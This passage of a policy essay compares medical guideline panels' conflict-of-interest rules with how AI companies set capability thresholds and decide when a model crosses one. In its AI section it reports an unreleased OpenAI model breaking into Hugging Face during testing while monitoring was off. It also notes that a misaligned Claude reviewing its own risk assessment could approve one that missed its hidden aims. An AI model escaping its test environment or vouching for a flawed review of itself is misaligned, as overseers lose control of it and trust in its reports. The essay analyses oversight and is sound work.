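Even full disclosure is hard to use. A doctor who learns that nine of 11 panel members have ties still can't tell where the panel would have put the cutoff without those ties. The members may not know either. In a survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, 7% of guideline authors thought industry ties had affected their own recommendations, but nearly 20% thought ties had affected their co-authors'.

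Disclosure might also make bias worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. These advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about their incentive, perhaps because they felt the warning gave them licence to exaggerate. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough. The effect may be weaker on guideline panels, where colleagues can check the evidence for themselves.

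### Limits on who sits and who votes

In 2011, the Institute of Medicine set standards for guideline panels that went beyond disclosure. Panel members should have no conflicts "whenever possible". If a panel needs members with conflicts, they should be a minority, and the chair should not be one of them. Members should sell investments that the guideline could affect and leave the advisory boards of affected companies. Funders should have no role in writing the guideline.

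These rules block different routes of influence. Recusal removes a member's vote, but the member can still persuade others before they vote. A chair can steer the discussion, so a chair's conflict matters more than another member's. If most members have no conflicts, those who do can't carry a vote by themselves. The rule on funders addresses cases such as a guideline on severe sepsis that covered Eli Lilly's own drug and was largely paid for by the company. Critics said the panel had neglected the drug's side effects. The panel and the company replied that the recommendations were based on good randomised trials.

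The Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that write guidelines, published nine principles for managing conflicts of interest in 2015. Its former chair, Amir Qaseem, said in the American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* that panels' handling of conflicts was "often unsatisfactory". The first principle listed in the limbic's *9 principles for managing conflicts of interest* is to exclude people with conflicts where possible. Under the others, panels should use standard disclosure forms, update disclosures regularly, appoint chairs without conflicts and have a committee oversee the rules. Experts with conflicts may join the discussion, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.

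Many panels have fallen well short of what the Institute of Medicine recommended. Most of the American guideline authors and chairs that Mooghali and colleagues checked had received industry payments, though some of the payments may have been unrelated to the guideline's subject.

### The heart associations' current rules

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which issued the 2017 blood pressure guideline, have some of the most detailed rules. They revised them in August 2025, and AHA/ACC's *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025) is looser in several ways than AHA/ACC's *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2023):

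| Rule | December 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How far back ties count, from the first meeting | 12 months | 6 months |
| Members without relevant ties | The chair and at least half of the members | At least 51%, counting the chair |
| The chair | No relevant ties | Relevant ties allowed if not "significant" |
| Small sums that don't count | Some meals | Some meals, and ties totalling $10,000 or less |
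| Members with a tie to a product under discussion | May discuss, but not draft or vote | May discuss, but not vote |
| Peer reviewers without relevant ties | 51% | No minimum |

A tie is relevant if the company makes a product that the guideline covers or a competing product. It is also relevant if the member or someone in their household could reasonably expect to gain or lose from the guideline. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites the rule on competitors as a model for organisations that evaluate AI. Industry employees can't serve at all, a rule that would disqualify most of the people who set AI companies' thresholds.

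Under the 2025 rules, a cardiologist who earned $100,000 advising a maker of blood pressure drugs has no relevant tie if the work stopped seven months before the panel's first meeting. A cardiologist who earned $9,000 from such companies during the six months that count has no relevant tie either, and both could vote on the cutoff. A member can also sell publicly traded shares just before the panel starts and immediately count as free of that tie. The rules for chairs are not entirely consistent. Shares worth $5,000 or more are "significant", which should rule a chair out, but ties totalling $10,000 or less are "not considered relevant", which would let in someone whose only tie is $7,000 in shares.

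Enforcement is stricter than on many panels. Staff check members' declarations against the government's Open Payments database when the panel forms and every six months after that. Members vote by confidential written ballot, staff and the chair check that the right people abstained, and the guideline lists the recusals. Members must not take on new relevant ties until the guideline is published. However, most of the rules do not apply to the joint committee that oversees the panels and approves each guideline as a whole. Its members only have to disclose their ties.

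The associations have also made recommendations harder to pass. *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) raised the required share of votes from more than 51% to more than 75%. In the invented 11-person panel used earlier, members' ties gave a doubtful change about an even chance of a majority. Under the new rule, the change would need nine votes, and its chance of passing would be about 3% with the ties and 1.5% without them. The rule would also block some good changes. A change that each member has an 80% chance of supporting would almost always win a majority, but it would get nine votes only 62% of the time.

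### Separating the evidence from the vote

A panel that reviews the evidence itself can influence the result before anyone votes, by choosing which studies to include and how much to trust them. The American College of Chest Physicians tried to prevent this in its guidelines on blood clots. According to the Institute of Medicine, the College put experts in research methods who had no conflicts of interest in charge of summarising the evidence and rating its quality. Clinical specialists, some of whom had conflicts, helped write the recommendations.

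According to Otto and colleagues, the heart associations set up a separate evidence review committee only when a question meets certain criteria. Otherwise, a panel member searches the literature with a librarian's help, compiles the evidence table and drafts the recommendation. The 2025 rules no longer bar members with ties from drafting, so such a member could in principle do all of this and abstain only from the vote. The family physicians complained, among other things, about the shortage of systematic reviews behind the 2017 blood pressure guideline.

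Members of the US Preventive Services Task Force are volunteers from primary care and prevention, and separate research centres review the evidence for them. Under the rules the Institute of Medicine described in 2011, the task force barred anyone who made more than $10,000 a year through expert testimony or similar work on the subject under review. The chair and vice chair decided whether smaller conflicts, including intellectual ones, called for disclosure or recusal.

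Some evidence suggests that the mix of professions on a panel affects its recommendations. The Institute of Medicine cites a review of 22 studies in which doctors who performed a procedure tended to consider it appropriate in more situations than other doctors did. In five studies that compared whole groups, groups with members from several professions generally made more cautious recommendations than groups from a single profession. More caution isn't necessarily better, though, and a panel without specialists could miss a real benefit.

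### Gestational diabetes as a test

Gestational diabetes is high blood sugar that doctors first find during pregnancy. It raises the risk of a large baby, which can lead to birth injuries, and of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in the mother. HAPO, a large study published in 2008, found that these risks rise steadily with blood sugar, so its results showed no natural cutoff.

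The International Association of Diabetes and Pregnancy Study Groups chose its threshold for diagnosing gestational diabetes by voting. According to *Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*, the association's panel considered setting the threshold at the blood sugar level where the odds of outcomes such as a large baby were 1.5, 1.75 or 2 times those at average blood sugar, and chose 1.75. If a woman with average blood sugar has a 10% chance of having a large baby, the three options correspond to chances of about 14%, 16% and 18%. The study behind these odds could show how many women would be diagnosed under each option, but not whether treating them would help.

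The new method was a single glucose tolerance test, in which one high reading out of three was enough for a diagnosis. American doctors mostly used two steps: a first test with a smaller dose of glucose and no fasting, then a longer test only for women whose first result was high.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel in March 2013 to decide whether to switch. Its 15 members included a patient representative, obstetricians, an economist and statisticians, according to NICHD, the NIH's child health institute. The panel included specialists but was separate from the group that had proposed the cutoffs. A government agency had commissioned an evidence review from the University of Alberta. *Application of One-Step IADPSG Versus Two-Step Diagnostic Criteria for Gestational Diabetes* reports that the reviewers screened 14,398 citations and included 97 studies, only six of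 them randomised trials. They confirmed that risk rose with blood sugar but found too little evidence to prefer the one-step test.

The panel recommended keeping the two-step approach to diagnosing gestational diabetes, but its statement, *NIH consensus development conference* (2013), said that resolving the uncertainties would justify revising this conclusion. "We left the door ajar," its chair, VanDorsten, said in MDedge's *Recommendations for gestational diabetes mellitus screening remain unchanged*. A commentary, *Diagnosing Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*, objected that the panel had preserved the status quo while the population of pregnant women was changing, and had contradicted the American Diabetes Association.

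Two large trials later tested the question. *A Pragmatic, Randomized Clinical Trial of Gestational Diabetes Screening* (Hillier, Pedula and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 23,792 American women to one-step or two-step testing. Of the women assigned to one-step testing, 16.5% were diagnosed, compared with 8.5% of the two-step group. But 8.9% of the one-step group had large babies, compared with 9.2% of the two-step group, a difference that could be due to chance. Caesarean sections, pre-eclampsia or high blood pressure, and deaths and injuries among babies were also about equally common in the two groups. Only 66% of the one-step group took their assigned test, compared with 92% of the two-step group, though adjusting for this barely changed the results.

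Crowther, Samuel and colleagues (2022) compared the cutoffs more directly in *Lower versus Higher Glycemic Criteria for Diagnosis of Gestational Diabetes*. They gave 4,061 women in New Zealand the same glucose test and randomly assigned each woman to the specialists' lower cutoffs or the country's higher ones. For fasting glucose, the cutoffs were 92 and 99 mg/dL. Under the lower cutoffs, 15.3% of women were diagnosed with gestational diabetes, compared with 6.1% under the higher ones. Large babies were about equally common in the two groups, at 8.8% and 8.9%. More women in the lower-cutoff group had induced labour, and more than twice as many took drugs for their blood sugar.

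These results support the panel's caution. AJMC's *How do screening methods for gestational diabetes compare* quotes an editorial in which Brian Casey judged the benefits in the American trial "insufficient to justify" the costs of diagnosing more women.

The specialists can point to a comparison that Crowther and colleagues planned in advance. It covered only women whose results fell between the two sets of cutoffs, who received a diagnosis and treatment in one group but not in the other:

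| Outcome | Treated (195 women) | Not treated (178 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Large baby | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Pre-eclampsia | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| Serious health outcome for the baby | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Induced labour | 56.9% | 30.3% |
| Drugs for blood sugar | 63.6% | 2.3% |
| Newborn treated for low blood sugar | 27.2% | 9.0% |

Doctors would have to treat eight or nine women to prevent one large baby, by these raw figures. After adjusting for differences between the women, Crowther and colleagues estimated the number at four, with a confidence interval from two to 17. Some of the extra cases of low blood sugar among newborns may have been found only because hospitals tested the babies of diagnosed mothers.

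Treatment could have helped these women this much without changing the trial's overall result, because they made up less than a tenth of the participants. Cutting their rate of large babies by 11.8 percentage points would lower the overall rate by about 1.1 points, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 2.9. Among all the other women, who received the same care in both groups, the share with large babies was 9.1% in the lower-cutoff group and 8.0% in the higher-cutoff group. That gap is probably due to chance, but it was just large enough to offset the benefit in the overall result. The American trial doesn't rule out such a benefit either. If the extra 8% of women diagnosed in it had benefited as much, large babies would have been about 10% less common, which is within the trial's margin of error.

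The subgroup was small, and its results need repeating. Still, the women in it were randomly assigned to their cutoffs, so this is better evidence than the specialists had when they voted. As the panel said, nobody had shown the wider diagnosis to be worthwhile, but the specialists may have been right that mild cases benefit from treatment. If so, some women who would have benefited went untreated in the years it took to run the trials.

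Independence from industry doesn't fully explain which bodies adopted the lower cutoffs. Crowther and colleagues list the World Health Organization among those that did, although it had rejected the American Diabetes Association's wider definition of prediabetes. The US Preventive Services Task Force did not adopt them.

### A checklist for changing a definition

Rules about members' ties do not tell a panel what evidence it needs. Doust and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Guidance for Modifying the Definition of Diseases*, which sets out eight questions for any panel that wants to change a definition. The right-hand column applies them to the lower cutoffs for gestational diabetes, using what the later trials found:

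| Item | Question | Gestational diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Change | How does the new definition differ from the old one? | Lower cutoffs, and one high reading is enough |
| Numbers | How many more people will have the condition? | About twice as many, or more |
| Trigger | What prompted the change? | The 2008 study of blood sugar and birth outcomes |
| Prognosis | How well does the new definition predict outcomes that matter? | Risk rises steadily, with no natural cutoff |
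| Measurement | How precise and accurate is the test? | A diagnosis can rest on a single reading |
| Benefit | What do the newly included people gain? | Possibly fewer large babies and less pre-eclampsia |
| Harm | What do they lose? | More induced labour, drugs and appointments |
| Balance | Does the benefit outweigh the harm? | Still disputed |

In 2013, nobody could have filled in the last three rows with results from a trial of the new cutoffs, and the same was true when the American Diabetes Association widened its definition of prediabetes. The checklist would have made the missing evidence obvious, though it would not have forbidden either change. It would also have required an assessment of harm, which the panels that Moynihan and colleagues studied had largely skipped.

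A checklist works the same way whoever is on the panel, and outsiders can see which questions the panel has left unanswered. But members still have to judge how many induced labours are worth accepting to avoid one case of pre-eclampsia, and a member with a stake could fill in the last row differently from one without.

### Panels led by family doctors

Moynihan returned to the problem in 2019 with Paul Glasziou and other researchers and family doctors. Health System Sustainability's *We Need New Rules for Defining Who Is Sick* describes their proposal to change both who defines diseases and how. People from primary care would lead the panels, and no member would have financial ties to companies that gain from wider definitions.

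Specialists mostly see people who are already ill or at high risk, while family doctors also see the healthy people whom a wider disease definition would label as ill. Family doctors have to weigh a new diagnosis against everything else a patient needs. They also have their own interests, since more diagnoses mean more work, or more income where insurers pay by the visit.

The blood pressure guidelines suggest that leaving this judgement to generalists also has risks. The family physicians' objections to the 2017 cutoff were reasonable for low-risk people. But these physicians also preferred the looser target for people over 60, and trials have since supported lower targets for many of those patients. A panel led by generalists but open to specialists' arguments might have done better on both questions. Nobody has compared such panels with ordinary ones, so this is a guess.

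The Institute of Medicine also recommended that each panel include a current or former patient and a representative of a patient or consumer organisation. The heart associations appoint at least one patient or lay member to each panel. A single patient or lay member can raise neglected harms but has little influence on a vote.

### Lost expertise and slow revision

The most common objection to excluding people with ties is that they often know the most. The Institute of Medicine accepted this. Researchers who have run trials may know things about a study's design or conduct that its published report leaves out, and in some fields there may be no substitute for them. Its solution was to consult these experts and have them review drafts without making them panel members. That keeps most of their knowledge available, though a consultant can't correct a misunderstanding that arises when the panel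 meets alone. The heart associations let people with ties stay for the discussion, but the chair can ask anyone who seems to be exerting undue influence to leave.

Exclusion also makes recruitment harder. Heart panel members must turn down new relevant ties until the guideline is published, which can mean giving up consulting work for a long time. The shorter look-back period and the $10,000 allowance make it easier to find specialists, which may be why the associations adopted them.

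Independent panels can also be slow, especially if they insist on trials. Eight years passed between the NIH panel's decision and the first of the two trials described above. Waiting is reasonable when a wider disease definition would label millions of people and the harm of leaving them out is modest, but it is harder to justify when the harm is severe or the subject is changing quickly.

Panels with industry ties can also be slow. Otto and colleagues describe complaints that the heart associations' guidelines took so long to publish that they missed recent trials. The associations now review the evidence on each topic at least twice a year. Since 2017 they have also written their guidelines in self-contained sections, so they can update one recommendation without revising the rest.

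## How do AI companies set their thresholds, and who decides that a model has crossed one?

AI companies' own employees write the capability thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. The American heart associations, by contrast, don't let industry employees sit on the panels that write their guidelines.

### The policies in force

The newest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Most of its structure dates from version 3.0, released in February. As GovAI explains, version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced two companion documents. In its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it lists safety goals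 that it describes as "ambitious but achievable" rather than as hard commitments.

One of the Roadmap's goals was for Anthropic to find ways around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal, made the comparison and announced the result.

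OpenAI has two policies. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still appears to be in force, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with a California law and a European code of practice. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older one "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

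OpenAI has since begun to rely on another method. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's protections by stage, with containment during research, close monitoring once staff use a model, and defences against misuse at release. A protection that every model gets at a given stage has one advantage over a capability threshold, because nobody first has to find that the model is dangerous.

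Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Other developers define their limits differently. Meta's February 2025 framework based its limit on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The limit xAI set in August 2025 was on behaviour, and a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. This tests the filters more than the model's knowledge. None of the twelve policies that METR counted in December 2025 came from a Chinese company, although Zhipu had promised one in Seoul. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

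### The same danger, different lines

The three main companies all have thresholds for biological weapons and for automated AI research. OpenAI has two levels for each, High and Critical.

| Company | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, known weapons | Doubles the pace of AI progress compared with 2018–2024 |
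| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
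| Google DeepMind (2025) | Gives people with low or medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

The thresholds for novices are similar, and all of them depend on an undefined word such as "significant". Suppose a model raised a novice's chance of building a working weapon from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. That tenfold increase could be called significant, but 999 in 1,000 novices would still fail. Two honest reviewers could both read the policy correctly and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

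OpenAI's wording is more precise about the baseline. It compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT. If each new model were instead compared with the previous year's tools, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold.

OpenAI justifies its High biological threshold by saying that terrorists without state backing could attack more often using known agents. It justifies its Critical threshold by saying that a new agent as bad as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and that society would have few defences. These are good reasons to worry about such abilities, but they don't explain why the High threshold refers to novices instead of, say, people with a biology degree and some laboratory experience. In the newer framework, OpenAI puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts"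 in its lowest tier.

The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the newer document, which follows legal definitions, it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The newer dollar figure is at least a hundred times lower, yet its middle tier for biological weapons has practically the same wording as the old High threshold. If OpenAI had derived its capability threshold from an amount of harm, a change that large would probably have changed the threshold too, although a novice with a known weapon could perhaps cause harm on either scale.

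For AI research, the gap between companies' thresholds is easier to see. Progress that used to take two years would take 12 months at Anthropic's threshold and about five months at the speed OpenAI uses to define Critical. A company moving at three times the old pace would be over Anthropic's threshold but, on speed alone, under OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure from different periods. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities as a whole, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to cross it.

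Anthropic's threshold is lower than OpenAI's, but its policy also requires a milder response. At Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At Anthropic's threshold, under version 3.0, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals on its Roadmap, according to GovAI. Anthropic also recommends that developers at this level make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but it doesn't promise to do so alone. The 2017 blood pressure panel similarly lowered its cutoff without advising drugs for everyone above it. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold, a few days after warning, according to Zinner, that it "may imminently meet" it.

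Anthropic wants milder consequences because, it argued, its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The incentive is real because the company that makes the declaration also pays for the safeguards. Milder consequences encourage honesty, but they also mean that each declaration protects the public less. A company could instead keep the heavy consequences and let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

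### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or outside assessments.

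Test scores alone don't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says that some tests can rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't establish that a model has one. The group therefore makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including how good the tests were. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This practice protects the public, but OpenAI doesn't promise to follow it every time.

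OpenAI sets out who has the last word in an appendix to the Preparedness Framework:

- The Safety Advisory Group recommends. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group.
- The chief executive or designee makes the final decision on whether to release a model and what risk to accept, and can do so without the group's participation.
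- The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The Safety Advisory Group can't provide independence because it is an internal adviser. If a drug company appointed a guideline panel, reappointed whichever members it liked each year and could ignore the panel's vote, readers would treat the panel as part of the company, however able its members were. The group can still be useful, since a written recommendation makes it awkward for a chief executive to do the opposite, and employees may ask for a summary of what the group recommended.

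The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has more formal power. But the Foundation also held about a quarter of the company's shares after a restructuring in October 2025, so it too gains when the company does well. The board and its committee also mainly act after management has made a decision, so they have little reason to examine a model that management has wrongly judged harmless.

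Neither of OpenAI's frameworks has a rule about the shares or bonuses of the people in this chain, or requires anyone with a financial stake to withdraw from a decision. OpenAI may have such rules in other company policies, but the public can't tell from these documents whether someone who would lose a bonus if a release were delayed is allowed to vote on delaying it. Even the mildest of the medical reforms required guideline panels to disclose more than this.

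The chief executive also decides, on the advisory group's recommendation, whether to change the Preparedness Framework. The same person can therefore set a threshold and decide whether a model has crossed it. For the newer framework, the advisory group, several department heads and other executives can propose changes, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. Important changes go to the board committee "for oversight", and the company must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. This is a useful check because a company that moved a threshold just before a model reached it would have to disclose the change.

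OpenAI largely decides when to involve outsiders. The company says it consults academics, industry bodies and the US government when deciding which capabilities are dangerous. It promises independent testing of a model if it thinks such testing is warranted and it is "available and feasible". The advisory group "may opt" to seek an independent opinion.

All of these people depend on evidence from the staff who do the testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

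Safeguards can depend on a company's own estimate of what a model can do, as a recent failure shows. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because, Constantin reports, the company had underestimated its capabilities. OpenAI has since required monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models above a certain level of capability, which takes roughly 20% more computing. Skipping the monitoring would have saved money, and outsiders cannot distinguish an honest underestimate from one influenced by that incentive, though nothing suggests that anyone deliberately set the estimate low to save money.

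### Who decides at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, led the work on version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, oversees compliance. GovAI lists several checks on both. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and staff with ordinary clearance can read the Risk Reports without redactions, so many people could notice a bad argument. Once a year an outside party reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures, which is a narrower question than whether it judged its models correctly.

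Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no counterpart at OpenAI. The company set up the Trust to help choose its board, and says the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it thinks the model adds little to the risk other developers already create, the Trust and the board must both approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer.

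This is the closest any of the three companies comes to the medical rules on financial ties. It keeps financial interests out of one part of the process, as the chest physicians did when they assigned the evidence summaries to people without conflicts. But the chest physicians' independent experts did their work first, and the specialists had to start from those summaries. At Anthropic, people with shares in the company produce the evidence and the draft conclusion, and the trustees respond to them. The powers the Trust gained in April cover only the review of a finding.

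A small bias in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it has been for AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

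Whether a model is found to have crossed a threshold also depends on how well it is tested. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts at a problem or having it reason step by step. Without these, a model can look less capable than it is. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. It deserves credit for publishing the lapse, which outsiders would have had trouble finding.

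Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Unusually, the chapter includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes that tired people miss. But its review is least useful in the most important case, where Claude itself is misaligned, because a model with hidden aims would have reason to approve an assessment that had failed to find them.

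GovAI writes that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", because the company chooses the goals, assesses whether it has met them and controls the redactions from its reports. An outside party has to check the redactions only if Anthropic has removed a lot from a report and the model is extremely capable, for instance able to replace large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. GovAI suggests that the company could help create them by promising to use them, and that it could require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company's own governance bodies approve safeguards.

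### What if a competitor is less careful?

Several policies have a competitor clause. OpenAI's says the company may weaken its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

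The case for such a clause is that safeguards do less good when attackers can go elsewhere. In the earlier invented example, safeguards that cost $10 million halved the risk of a $10 billion disaster, and society wanted them once the probability of disaster passed 0.2%. If most attackers could switch to an unprotected rival, the same safeguards might remove only 5% of the risk, and society's own threshold would rise to 2%. Below that, the safeguards would cost money and burden legitimate users while preventing little harm.

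Every developer can make the same argument. Suppose a reckless company releases a dangerous model, and five others each weaken their safeguards on the grounds that this adds only 10% to the existing risk. Each of them might be right, but together they would raise the risk by 61% (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). The clause also gives the least careful developer considerable influence over everyone else's standards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but OpenAI could keep it by being only slightly more protective.

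A company that wants to use the clause also decides whether its conditions hold. GovAI points out that the company would have an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. OpenAI's requirement of a public announcement helps, but its advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore count in favour of a release without anyone formally invoking the clause.

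Other companies have put similar conditions elsewhere in their policies. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe has much the same effect as a competitor clause, because a model can't meet that test if a rival's model already offers the same help.

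A footnote in Anthropic's earlier policies let the company relax its promises, at first only in an extreme emergency and later if any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic makes weaker promises than before, which it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if the cost is comparable.

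GovAI first reacted badly to this change but came to prefer it, because an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would break under pressure. Its staff had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The point about credibility is fair, but accepting it means accepting what critics of voluntary policies have long said, that a company in a race will not make a large sacrifice alone. GovAI argues that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for regulation.

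### Guidance from the industry's own association

Companies also work together on thresholds through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In its guidance, the Forum favours capability thresholds but lets each member choose its own level.

OpenAI names the Forum among the sources of feedback it may use to decide which capabilities create a risk of severe harm. Since OpenAI helped found the Forum and belongs to it, this feedback comes partly from OpenAI itself and otherwise from companies with similar interests. The Forum is like a medical guideline panel made up entirely of drug company employees. Its members have relevant knowledge, since AI companies hold much of the evidence on what their models can do. That makes the Forum a sensible place to share test methods and descriptions of threats, but it is poorly suited to deciding how much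 risk the public should bear, because none of the people who would bear that risk are members.

A common threshold for all members would prevent companies from gaining an advantage over each other by choosing a higher one. But the companies could agree on a level that suited all of them, and outsiders might mistake that agreement for scientific consensus.

### How outsiders rate the policies

The most detailed rating comes from a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, which used 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Overall scores for the twelve policies ranged from 8% to 35%. The ratings predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's newer framework, so the current texts might score differently. They also measure only what companies have written, so a company could score well with a policy that it ignored.

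The standard may be unfair, since AI has nothing like aviation's accident records. A company that invented a precise probability to satisfy the raters would give the public false confidence. OpenAI similarly calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its own plans, because AI models behave in new ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power.

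The objection holds for some of the criteria, especially those that require numerical limits on risk, but it can't explain most of the shortfall. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 52% just by adopting the best practices found among the twelve policies. Even the top scorer fell 17 points short of that, and lack of data is a weak excuse for omitting a practice that another AI company has adopted with the same lack of data. Companies could fill some of the plainest gaps without any data, such as by stating who may overrule the chief executive, or whether the people judging a model own shares that would fall if they judged it dangerous.

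## Have AI companies changed their thresholds as their models approached them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their policies many times since 2023, often within weeks of releasing a model that the changed rule would have covered. The companies usually attribute the revisions to what they have learned, but critics suspect them of removing obstacles to their own products.

### Learning or self-interest?

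Timing alone can't show whether a company changed a threshold because it had learned more about it or because the threshold had started to cost money. Both happen when a model gets close to the threshold. The company learns most at that point because it doesn't have to decide what the wording means until then.

Companies also release models so often that some policy changes will come just before a release by chance. If a company releases a major model every 60 days, a policy change on a random date has about a 23% chance of falling in the two weeks before a release (14/60). Even if a self-interested company made all its changes in those two weeks, a given change would be only about four times as likely to fall there as one made on a random date (1/0.23).

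The direction of the changes is more informative. A company that was only learning should tighten some rules and loosen others, whereas a self-interested one would mostly loosen them. It would also help if companies announced changes in advance, because they could then leave the old rule in force for the model that prompted the change. Published reasons are weaker evidence, since a self-interested company can give them too, but they count for more if they come with new findings.

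### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and operate independently. In October 2024, the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had chosen was dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

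Anthropic also relaxed two rules that it had just failed to follow. It disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It had not designed its tests in one area to show the safety margin that the old policy required, and it dropped the numerical margin. The lapses were small, and the company's explanation that rushing makes tests worse is plausible, but both changes made the rules easier to follow.

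In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also withdrew a promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dangerous capabilities don't come in neat groups, so it made more sense to reconsider all the thresholds at each upgrade. Anthropic moved up a level about seven weeks later, when the old promise would have required it to have the next level's evaluations defined.

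### OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025

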